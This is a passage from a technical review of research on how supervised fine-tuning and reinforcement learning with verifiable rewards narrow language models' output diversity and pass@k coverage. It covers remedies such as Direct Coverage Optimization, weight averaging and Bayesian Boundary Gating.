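They call this Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO). Its effect is easiest to see from the gradient. The slope of the standard loss in p is $-1/p$, and the slope of the new loss is $-N(1-p)^{N-1}/(1-(1-p)^N)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the factor by which DCO multiplies the standard gradient of each example:

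$$F=\frac{Np(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}.$$

For N = 1 the factor is 1, so DCO is the same as standard training. For N = 256 it is 0.88 when p is 0.001, 0.21 when p is 0.01, and 0.03 when p is 0.02. Once an answer is likely to turn up within N samples, making it more certain barely reduces the loss, so the example has almost no further effect on training. Easy problems reach this point first.

A batch full of such examples would teach the model very little, so the researchers replaced any example whose factor was below 0.3. At N = 256, this removes a problem once the probability of its answer reaches about 0.8%, a very low threshold by the standards of ordinary training.

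Among models trained with different values of N, those with N close to k had the best pass@k. Standard training did poorly at large k, and models trained for large N did poorly at small k. DCO therefore lets a developer train a model for a given number of attempts, but the developer needs to know that number before training.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

The effect was much milder when Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on full worked solutions.

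| Epoch | Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | DCO (N = 64) | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Standard | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | DCO (N = 64) | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Standard | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | DCO (N = 64) | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

With the standard loss, pass@64 rose by more than 10 points between epochs 1 and 3 and then fell by 0.8 points. The standard errors of the figures before and after the drop are 0.4 and 0.6 points, so the drop could easily be noise. The model's confidence in its most likely final answer also grew less than in the runs without working, which fits the overconfidence explanation.

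DCO still gave a clear gain at epoch 5, raising pass@64 by 3.4 points, but it lowered pass@1 by 2.1 points. It also adds much more compute here than for answers without working, where the extra compute is negligible. Many different texts can lead to the same final answer, so nobody can compute the answer's total probability exactly. The researchers sampled 64 solutions per training problem to estimate it, which they say takes about ten times as much compute as the training step itself.

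### Averaging early and late weights

To study how samples change during training, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased problems derived from GSM8K and MATH, then drew 100 solutions per test problem. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier.

For Gemma on GSM8K, diversity fell on all three measures: the number of distinct final answers, the number of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and how much the solutions differed in meaning, measured with text embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers. The drop in distinct operation sequences indicates that the model was converging on a single line of reasoning for each problem. A drop in distinct answers alone would not show this, because the model might still have been reaching the same answer in several ways.

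Their remedy is a variant of WiSE-FT, a method that Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022 to make fine-tuned models more reliable on unfamiliar data. It takes two saved versions of the same model and averages them parameter by parameter:

$$w=\tfrac12 w_{\text{early}}+\tfrac12 w_{\text{late}}.$$

Dang and colleagues used the model saved after the first epoch as the early version. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either of the originals.

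The average beat the better of the two versions on each score, with a higher pass@1 than the late version and a higher pass@k than the early one. Both of its scores kept rising as the late version trained for longer, so pass@k no longer peaked early.

Simpler remedies did not achieve this. Stopping training when pass@k peaks gives up the later gains in pass@1. Raising the temperature improved pass@k for the late versions, but it stayed below that of the final averaged model at every temperature up to 1.6, and the average accuracy of single samples fell. In terms of the bias-variance bound, raising the temperature lowers the variance across problems but raises the average error, while averaging the weights lowers both. The bound doesn't explain why averaging the weights has this effect.

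On MATH, the averaged Gemma model also did 5 to 7% better than the late version when a scoring model or a majority vote chose among each model's samples. When used as starting points for GRPO, the averaged models reached a higher pass@1 with less data than the early or late versions.

### Choices that the training data does not explain

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the training solutions, which DCO and weight averaging leave unchanged, are a large part of the problem. A worked solution often reaches a point, which they call a "fork in the road", where it takes one of several reasonable paths without giving a reason. A model trained to imitate the solution has to learn the choice anyway, and may do so from irrelevant details of the question.

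They first tested this idea on an artificial task. Each prompt defines a set of variables, such as m = n + 12 and k = m + 3, and asks for the value of one of them. The definitions form two long chains that start from the same variable, and only one chain contains the target. The researchers wrote the training solutions in two ways:

- **Forward** solutions start at the shared variable and compute each value in turn. The very first step has to pick a chain, and nothing written before it indicates which one is right.
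- **Reverse** solutions start at the target and substitute its definition, then the next one, back to the start. Each step has only one possible continuation.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, on 6,400 examples for 16 epochs. With reverse solutions, both models quickly became and remained almost perfect at every k. With forward solutions, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. The models became very confident in their choice of chain, whether it was right or wrong. Shuffling the definitions could change that choice, even though their order is mathematically irrelevant.

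Choosing between the two branches with equal probability and then calculating correctly would give a pass@8 of 0.996, compared with 0.5 for a fixed choice that is right on half the problems.

Forward and reverse solutions differ in the direction of their calculations as well as in the fork, so Nguyen and colleagues added a control. They kept the forward order but began each solution with a sentence that lists the variables the target depends on and then names the right branch. With this change, the collapse disappeared. For Qwen, pass@1 rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and pass@32 from 0.99 to 1.00. For EvoLM, pass@1 rose from 0.32 to 0.80 and pass@32 from 0.94 to 1.00.

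This is good evidence that the direction of the calculation is not the cause. But besides justifying the choice, the added sentence lists the variables along the reverse path, so the model works backwards to the right branch before it commits. The control shows that the model keeps its coverage when it can work out the choice. A vaguer explanation, such as why a solution uses algebra instead of a diagram, might not have the same effect.

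### The same mix of styles, arranged differently

Nguyen and colleagues then moved to real mathematics problems from GSM8K, with solutions either in ordinary language or as Python code. Both versions of the training data contained equal numbers of solutions in each style. Each problem had solutions in only one style in the first version and in both styles in the second.

When each problem had solutions in only one style, pass@1 rose throughout, but pass@k at large k eventually fell sharply. The model came to answer some test questions almost always in code and others almost always in prose. When every problem had solutions in both styles, the model kept using both, and pass@k fell only slightly. The same contrast appeared with a larger model, Olmo-3-7B.

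A diverse dataset can still teach a model to approach each problem in only one way. If a problem appears only with a code solution, the model can learn to use features of that problem as a cue to write code. Training on both kinds of solution to the same problem removes that cue. This is a reason to collect several kinds of solution for the same problems when the total number of solutions is fixed.

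Plausible alternatives are common in ordinary mathematical text. *LP-SFT* (2026) counts them in base models' solutions to 300 MATH problems. Across 87,151 positions, Qwen3-4B assigned a probability of at least 5% to 40,227 alternative tokens, or nearly one for every two positions. Many of these are presumably different wordings, so the count does not show how many affect the answer.

### Missing solutions may only be rare

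Cobbe and colleagues' chart did not show whether the missing solutions were gone or only rare. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in their own models by picking the first token of each answer uniformly at random from the eight most probable, then letting the model continue as usual.

In late stages of training on GSM8K-style problems, this raised pass@k well above that of default sampling, so the model could still produce at least some of the lost solutions. The first token also affects the answers of models trained on long reasoning. In versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's models, starting with "Okay" tended to produce long answers with more checking, while other openings led to short, direct ones.

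Nguyen and colleagues conclude that varying the first token works better than raising the temperature, but their results support this mainly for lightly trained models. After one epoch, pass@32 for Qwen was 0.88 with varied first tokens and 0.81 at temperature 1.3. After eight epochs, when there is more lost coverage to recover, the scores were 0.87 and 0.86. For EvoLM, they were 0.60 and 0.53 after one epoch, and 0.70 with both methods after eight. The first token may well be an important branching point, but raising the temperature recovered about as much coverage in the models trained for longer. Varying the first token did keep a small advantage in pass@1, at 0.17 against 0.15 for EvoLM after eight epochs.

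Results from Dang and colleagues also suggest that many solutions remain available. On GSM8K, four ordinary samples from the final version of their Qwen model included a correct answer for 65% of problems, while the model's four most probable distinct answers would have included one for 81%. Ordinary sampling wastes attempts on repeated answers, and wastes more as a model becomes more confident.

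### How much narrowing does accuracy require?

Some loss of diversity is unavoidable when a model improves, because a model that stops making mistakes no longer produces a variety of wrong answers. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) separated this loss from any other loss of diversity. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to play tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, for which they could compute every optimal move.

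They measured diversity as entropy, which is 0 bits if the model always plays the same move and 1 bit if it plays two moves equally often. Suppose a position has n legal moves, m of them optimal, and the model plays an optimal move with probability p. Its entropy is highest if it divides p equally among the optimal moves and 1 − p equally among the others. This gives a ceiling of

$$H_{\max}=h(p)+p\log_2 m+(1-p)\log_2(n-m),$$

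where $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of the choice between playing well and playing badly. Sha and colleagues call it the iso-accuracy entropy ceiling, because it is the greatest diversity possible at a given accuracy.

In a position with five legal moves, two of them optimal, a model that moves at random has an entropy of 2.32 bits. A model's entropy can be at most 1.53 bits at 90% accuracy and at most 1 bit at perfect accuracy, so perfect play requires a loss of 1.32 bits. A model that always picks the same optimal move loses another bit without becoming more accurate.

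Sha and colleagues found that diversity dropped steeply in the first few epochs of standard fine-tuning, before accuracy was high, and ended up well below the ceiling. The training data showed only one optimal move per position. When they trained on all the optimal moves, using the same positions and number of examples, diversity stayed closer to the ceiling. The resulting model was about as accurate as the standard one on positions from the training data if it wrote out its reasoning, but often less accurate if it didn't.

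The true gap between the entropy and the ceiling is probably smaller than the measured gap, because the researchers estimated entropy from eight samples per position. Such an estimate cannot exceed 3 bits and tends to be too low, while the ceiling does not have this error. The comparison between the two kinds of training data is more reliable because both estimates used eight samples.

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 did little to reverse the narrowing. It increased the entropy of complete games by only 0.09 for the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.73 for the original.

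Sha and colleagues did not measure pass@k. Because pass@k depends only on p, diversity can be below the ceiling without lowering it. Pass@k falls only when the model settles on a wrong move. Diversity below the ceiling means that the model narrowed more than its accuracy required, but some of that narrowing may be harmless.

### Diversity across the stages of training

Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with other stages. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the public checkpoints from every training stage of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries and stories, and used text embeddings to measure how far the outputs differed in meaning.

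The checkpoints come from three lines of training. The Think models are first fine-tuned on reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models are first fine-tuned on a broader set of sources, without the reasoning. Both lines then go through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then through reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models go through only reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

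| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the larger SFT drop in the Think models to their narrow data, which came from only two teachers. The comparison with the Instruct models is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct models' SFT started from the Think model after its SFT stage. Their −38 is therefore a partial recovery from −62. Still, training on broader data brought some diversity back.

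The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity, but most of them improved little on GSM8K. Their greedy accuracy was 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Like Sha and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues asked how much of the loss in diversity came from removing errors. They compared the diversity of all outputs with that of the correct ones. When they looked only at correct outputs, 57% to 64% of the loss remained on mathematics tasks, 83% on a test of following instructions, and 38% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. Under 10% remained on HumanEval, so most of the diversity lost there consisted of wrong programs.

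The effect on coverage was small. On GSM8K, every model had a pass@16 between 94% and 97%, despite the large differences in diversity. On HumanEval, Think had a higher pass@1 than Instruct (87.7% against 81.2%) but a lower pass@16 (95.7% against 98.2%). The trade-off would predict this reversal, but the gap at k = 16 is four of the 164 problems.

These measurements cover only the final answers, because Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning text first. Two short answers to a mathematics question can look identical even when the reasoning behind them was quite different. They also had the Think models answer without reasoning, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks but did not restore diversity. They conclude that the collapse is in the weights and that changes at inference time alone cannot fix it. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is too strong. They tested only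 one such change in that experiment, and Nguyen and colleagues recovered some coverage with another.

### Small models and mathematics benchmarks

Most of the clear drops in pass@k come from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters that were trained for many epochs on a narrow set of problems. With small models, researchers can train many versions and change one factor at a time. Nguyen and colleagues needed this control to make their case about forks, because finished commercial models differ from one another in too many ways. Such experiments can show that a mechanism exists, but they provide little evidence of how large its effect is in a model trained on millions of varied examples.

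The 70-billion-parameter run by Chen, Raventós and colleagues shows that a larger model can still lose coverage. But it used answers without written reasoning, the setting where the smaller model lost the most. A stronger model that writes out its reasoning may solve most problems in a benchmark nearly every time, leaving little coverage to lose. Olmo 3 is already close to this point on GSM8K at 16 samples.

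On mathematics benchmarks with short answers, lucky guesses can also inflate coverage, as in the AIME results, and pass@k does not show when a model has lost one of two valid methods for solving a problem.

In an experiment closer to current practice, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of mathematics, science and coding questions with long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on the 2024 AIME. Its answers became less varied, and pass@k grew more slowly after the early epochs but did not fall. Averaging the weights from epoch 3 with the final ones again improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The evidence is weak because the test had only 30 problems, but it suggests that long fine-tuning on broader data may lead to a smaller gain in coverage rather than a loss.

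## Experiments with reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Supervised fine-tuning narrows a model towards the solutions in its training data. RLVR usually raises pass@1 but often lowers coverage once k reaches the tens or hundreds. In principle, RLVR could avoid this loss, because the model is trained on its own attempts and could keep every method that works while dropping only the mistakes. Researchers disagree about what the loss means, and about whether trained models can solve problems they could not solve before.

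### Where the base model overtakes

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR at large k. Its main mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Another group had trained these models with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same prompt and drew up to 1,024 samples per problem at temperature 0.6.

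The trained models led at k = 1 on all six mathematics benchmarks. As k grew, the base models overtook them, usually when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

For some tests, the researchers listed which problems each model solved at least once. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of LiveCodeBench coding problems, the trained model solved one problem that the base model didn't, and failed to solve four that the base model did. After training, more problems had a success rate near 1, but more also had a rate of exactly 0, which matches the split described earlier.

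One possible explanation is that the trained model samples less randomly. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until the entropy of its outputs matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9 and raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness explains at most part of the loss.

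A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly above its base model across the whole pass@k curve, including at large k. Training on a stronger model's solutions is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so supervised fine-tuning can widen coverage as well as narrow it.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model could already produce all of the trained model's reasoning. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to a text's tokens on average. For two AIME problems, the base model had low perplexity on the trained model's solutions. Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide low probabilities at the steps that matter. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, lowering the probability of ten tokens from nearly 1 to 0.01 raises perplexity by less than 5%, but it makes the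 whole text 10²⁰ times less probable.

### Answers gained and lost

A pass@k curve shows only the net change. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted gains and losses separately in *The Invisible Leash*. They drew thousands of samples per problem, up to 8,192 in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles, and recorded which correct answers each model found. The tests covered mathematics, science, logic, factual questions and code.

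| Trained model | Found before and after | Found only after training | Found only before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because an answer that turns up about once in several thousand samples can easily appear for one model and not the other. Chance alone would produce roughly equal gains and losses, so it cannot explain 48 gains against 175 losses, but it could explain 16 against 23.

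The losses were also small. The smallest model lost about 7% of the answers its starting model had found, and the two largest lost about 1%. ProRL, which trained for much longer than most such models, gained coverage on some puzzles, including a harder version of graph colouring. It lost coverage on others, such as counting legs and working out family relationships.

Wu and colleagues also report that, at pass@8192 on the 2024 AIME, ProRL's starting model solved 28 problems (93.3%) and ProRL solved 25 (83.3%). These scores are weak evidence about reasoning, because 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer to an AIME problem.

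### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Yue and colleagues expected this objection, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning through them. The base model had a sound solution for 5 of the 6 remaining rarely solved problems, with one more unclear, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

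In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked reasoning on a larger scale. Their score, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. Another language model judged each chain of thought several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it that another group had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems.

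With ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained model. With the stricter score, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized their answers.

If the judge accepts some faulty reasoning, the base model's score rises at large k. For example, if a model guesses the right answer in 1% of samples and the judge wrongly passes 5% of those guesses, the model's CoT-Pass@1024 is still 0.40. Such mistakes would hide a real difference between the models rather than create one. But if the judge rejects sound reasoning because it is short or untidy, this probably lowers the base model's score more. Wen and colleagues checked by hand cases where a model reached the right answer but the judge passed none of its reasoning,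 and they agreed with the rejections.

The advantage also depended on the test. On MATH-500 (a standard set of 500 MATH problems) and AMC23, the base model's coverage was similar to the trained model's even with the stricter score, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model may have seen the easier problems before, and that Minerva's free-form physics answers differ too much from the whole-number answers in the training data. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for wider coverage in mathematics comes from one pair of models and 60 AIME problems.

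Code gives cleaner evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B had higher pass@k than its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, for k up to 1,024. Skywork-OR1 also had higher pass@k than its starting model on version 6, but at large k the difference came only from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on LiveCodeBench with other trained models, and guessing cannot explain this disagreement.

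### Tests that stop at ten samples

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested published models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* and found no consistent collapse. The table shows the change in pass@k, in points, for two models trained by reinforcement learning from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Model and test | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
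| DeepScaleR, AIME 2024 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| DeepScaleR, AMC23 | +6.1 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought, AIME 2024 | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| II-Thought, AIME 2025 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| II-Thought, AMC23 | +6.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 |

These results are consistent with those of Yue and colleagues, whose base models mostly overtook the trained models at larger k. In five of the six rows, the trained model's advantage is smaller at k = 10 than at k = 1, as expected if the curves cross at a larger k.

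The differences are also hard to tell from noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that pass@1 on these small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across repeated runs of the same model. Averaging ten runs, as they did, reduces the noise, but changes of one or two points on 30 or 40 problems still mean little. They also found that most models trained by reinforcement learning from distilled starting points did not have a significantly higher pass@1 than their starting points. For these models, there may be no gain in precision to weigh against any loss of coverage.

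### Why success narrows

The theorem by Dang and colleagues, described earlier, shows that reinforcement learning without a penalty for drifting from the starting model eventually puts all the probability on one of several equally good actions.

A small calculation shows how an early lead grows. Suppose a model uses correct method A with probability 0.5, correct method B with probability 0.2, and a wrong method with probability 0.3. It stores a numerical score for each method and turns the scores into probabilities. In REINFORCE, the average change in the score of method i is

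$$\eta\,p_i\,(r_i-J),$$

where η is the step size, $p_i$ the method's probability, $r_i$ its reward and J the average reward, here 0.7. With η = 1, the score of A rises by 0.15, that of B rises by 0.06, and that of the wrong method falls by 0.21. The new probabilities are 0.56, 0.20 and 0.23. Both correct methods have gained, but A has gained far more, only because the model already used it more often.

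Average steps shrink as J approaches 1, so they may not eliminate B on their own. The theorem concerns training on random draws, where chance can keep increasing the lead. It explains a loss of methods but not of solved problems, which requires that training on one problem make correct answers rarer on others through the parameters they share.

In the theorem, a penalty for drifting keeps the good actions in their original proportions. Yue and colleagues tried a small penalty in a real model and found similar pass@1 but much lower pass@128. This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns different correct answers to one problem, while pass@128 depends mostly on problems where correct answers are rare. But it is a reason not to rely on the penalty to protect coverage.

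Rath and colleagues compared GRPO with two variants of rejection-sampling fine-tuning and found that training a model on its own correct solutions does not always reduce its diversity. Both methods reinforce correct solutions that the model wrote, but GRPO also makes its wrong attempts less probable. Over three runs of each method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the number of different final answers among 32 samples fell by 1.30 per problem with GRPO and rose by 0.56 and 0.52 with the two fine-tuning variants. Token entropy fell by 0.055 with GRPO and rose by about 0.03 with both variants.

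Much of the difference in answer counts comes from accuracy, because a model that is right more often has fewer chances to give different wrong answers. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers, the gap shrank to between 2% and 3%. This effect of accuracy does not apply to the larger difference, reported earlier, in the wording of correct solutions.

GRPO clearly led on GSM8K at pass@1, by about 6 points. There was no clear difference between the methods at pass@8 or pass@32, although with 100 problems the experiment could have missed a difference of 2 or 3 points. On 100 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, GRPO was also ahead at k = 1 and 2, but the researchers couldn't distinguish the methods from k = 4 onward, even though pass@16 was below 67% and left plenty of room for improvement.

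On those hard problems, the untrained model scored higher than all the trained ones at every k. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning significantly lowered pass@k at k = 1, 2 and 4, by 3 to 3.5 points. GRPO's gap below the untrained model grew from 0.7 points at k = 1 to 3.7 at k = 16, but was never statistically significant. GRPO's lead over fine-tuning therefore reflects a smaller drop from the untrained model, which comparing only the trained models would not have shown.

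### When to stop training

The trade-off worsens with more training. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, using the step-150 model for GRPO. All six had slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH-500, and three did on the Omni-MATH test problems. These results weaken the general claim that RLVR reduces coverage.

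Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) focused on the timing in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem in each epoch. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. Averaged over two sets of hard problems, Minerva and OlympiadBench, pass@1 moved from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

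They attribute this to the problems that training still works on. By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems in seven or eight of its eight attempts, up from 16% at the start. More practice on those problems can hardly raise their pass@256, but it keeps making the model's outputs less diverse. This already applies to a problem solved in only one of eight attempts, since its estimated p is 1/8 and pass@256 at that p is practically 1.

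This argument is slightly too strong, because one success in eight samples can be luck. A problem with p = 0.005 has a 4% chance of producing at least one success in eight, and its pass@256 is only 0.72. But most problems with an observed success probably have little coverage left to gain.

The researchers also tracked the individual problems behind the falling average. After each epoch, they retested the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved as training continued. A problem with a per-sample success probability of p = 0.002 has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 samples, so the problems that "became solvable" may already have had rare correct solutions that training made more common.

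They then trained separate models, each only on problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts: none, one, four or all eight. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both hard benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail, because equal rewards give every attempt an advantage of zero. Chen, Zheng and colleagues made learning possible in this case by giving every wrong attempt a reward of −1. This lowers the probability of the sampled mistakes, which leaves more probability for all other responses, including any correct solution.

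**Bayesian Boundary Gating** turns the finding into a training rule. It weights each problem by the slope of pass@k in p, $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. The true p is unknown, so the method begins by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, updates this belief after seeing m successes in n attempts, and averages the rate over the result. The problem then receives the weight

$$u(m)=k\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{n-m+j}{n+1+j}.$$

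With n = 8 and k = 16, the values used in the main experiments, the weight is 6.0 for no successes, 2.1 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. For four or more successes, the weight is below the cutoff of 0.09, so the method skips the problem.

The researchers combined this rule with W-RF, an existing method that gives correct attempts less weight than wrong ones. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages.

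| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Boundary Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Boundary Gating kept most of the gain in pass@1 without lowering pass@256 coverage below the base model's on any of the four tests. It raised coverage only on the 2025 AIME, by 3 problems out of 30. Stopping W-RF after 5 epochs also recovered much of the lost coverage, without a new method. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set, so the best stopping point will probably differ for other models and training sets.

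### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model scores zero on a problem if it runs out of tokens before answering. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, argues that pass@1 comparisons mix this failure to finish with the quality of the reasoning. The study covers 20 publicly released models trained by reinforcement learning, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the models they started from. The starting models all wrote long reasoning before answering even without this training. Yang drew eight answers per problem on physics and mathematics tests.

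The method divides each change in pass@1 into three parts. Reach is the trained model's pass@1 on problems that its starting model answered wrongly in all eight attempts, minus the same quantity with the models swapped. The subtraction matters because eight failures can be bad luck for either model. Yang then divides the rest of the change into finishing, which means answering before the tokens run out, and reliability, which means being right once finished. If f is the share of attempts that finish and a is the accuracy of finished attempts, these two parts are

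$$F=(f_{\text{new}}-f_{\text{old}})\,a_{\text{new}},\qquad P=f_{\text{old}}\,(a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{old}}).$$

If training raises f from 0.50 to 0.75 and a from 0.80 to 0.84, pass@1 rises from 0.40 to 0.63. Of that 23-point gain, 21 points come from finishing more often and 2 from greater reliability.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in real models. Much of the trained models' advantage disappeared when the starting models could use more tokens. On problems where the trained models had done better at the 4,000-token limit, they had scored 68%. The starting models' score on those problems rose from 44% to 80% when they could use 64,000 tokens.

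Sixteen of the 20 models were trained with limits that their starting models rarely hit. At those limits, reliability on physics rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing added 0.2 points. Reach was at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets.

Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Of these, 121 came from comparisons with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. With 56 more attempts, the starting models solved the problem in 87 of the 121 cases. In another 22, the difference disappeared when both models answered again, and in 9 it was only in the form of the answer, such as giving the letter of an option, which left 3 real differences. Yang read the other 23 cases without further sampling and found 2 more.

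For problems that the starting model solved only sometimes, language models compared its failed solutions with the trained model's successful ones and identified a decisive step in 26 cases. All 26 steps also appeared in the starting model's attempts, although it often failed to carry them through. This supports the view that the trained models used existing knowledge more reliably, but no person checked the language models' comparisons.

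Eight samples are far too few to detect the loss of rare solutions, so the study provides little evidence about coverage at k = 256. Its definition of reach is also strict, since it excludes problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish. Counting those would raise ProRL's reach to 6.7 points at its training limit of about 8,000 tokens. ProRL also accounted for two of the five real physics wins, so very long training on varied tasks may add more than the usual short runs on mathematics.

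### A few decisive tokens

The base model may already contain all the steps, but they still have to be selected. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, mixed two models during decoding to find which choices matter. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. At each token, their procedure uses the trained model's top choice if it differs from the base model's, and otherwise samples from the base model.

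The two models' top choices differed at only about 4% of positions. Replacing the base model's choices with the trained model's at those positions raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain achieved by the trained model, which scored 19.3%. Each replacement also changes what the base model writes next. The average solution grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

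Part of the effect comes from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its pass@1 to 13.2%. Also using the base model's top choice wherever the two models disagreed raised it only to 14.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore came from the trained model's choices, not just from less random sampling at those points. The trained model also writes "Wait" often, but the word helps only in the right places. Forcing the base model by rule to write it after certain passages lowered pass@1 to 4.5%.

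The mixture also kept more coverage. Zhang and colleagues measured this in a separate run with hundreds of samples per problem.

| Decoding | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with replacements | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

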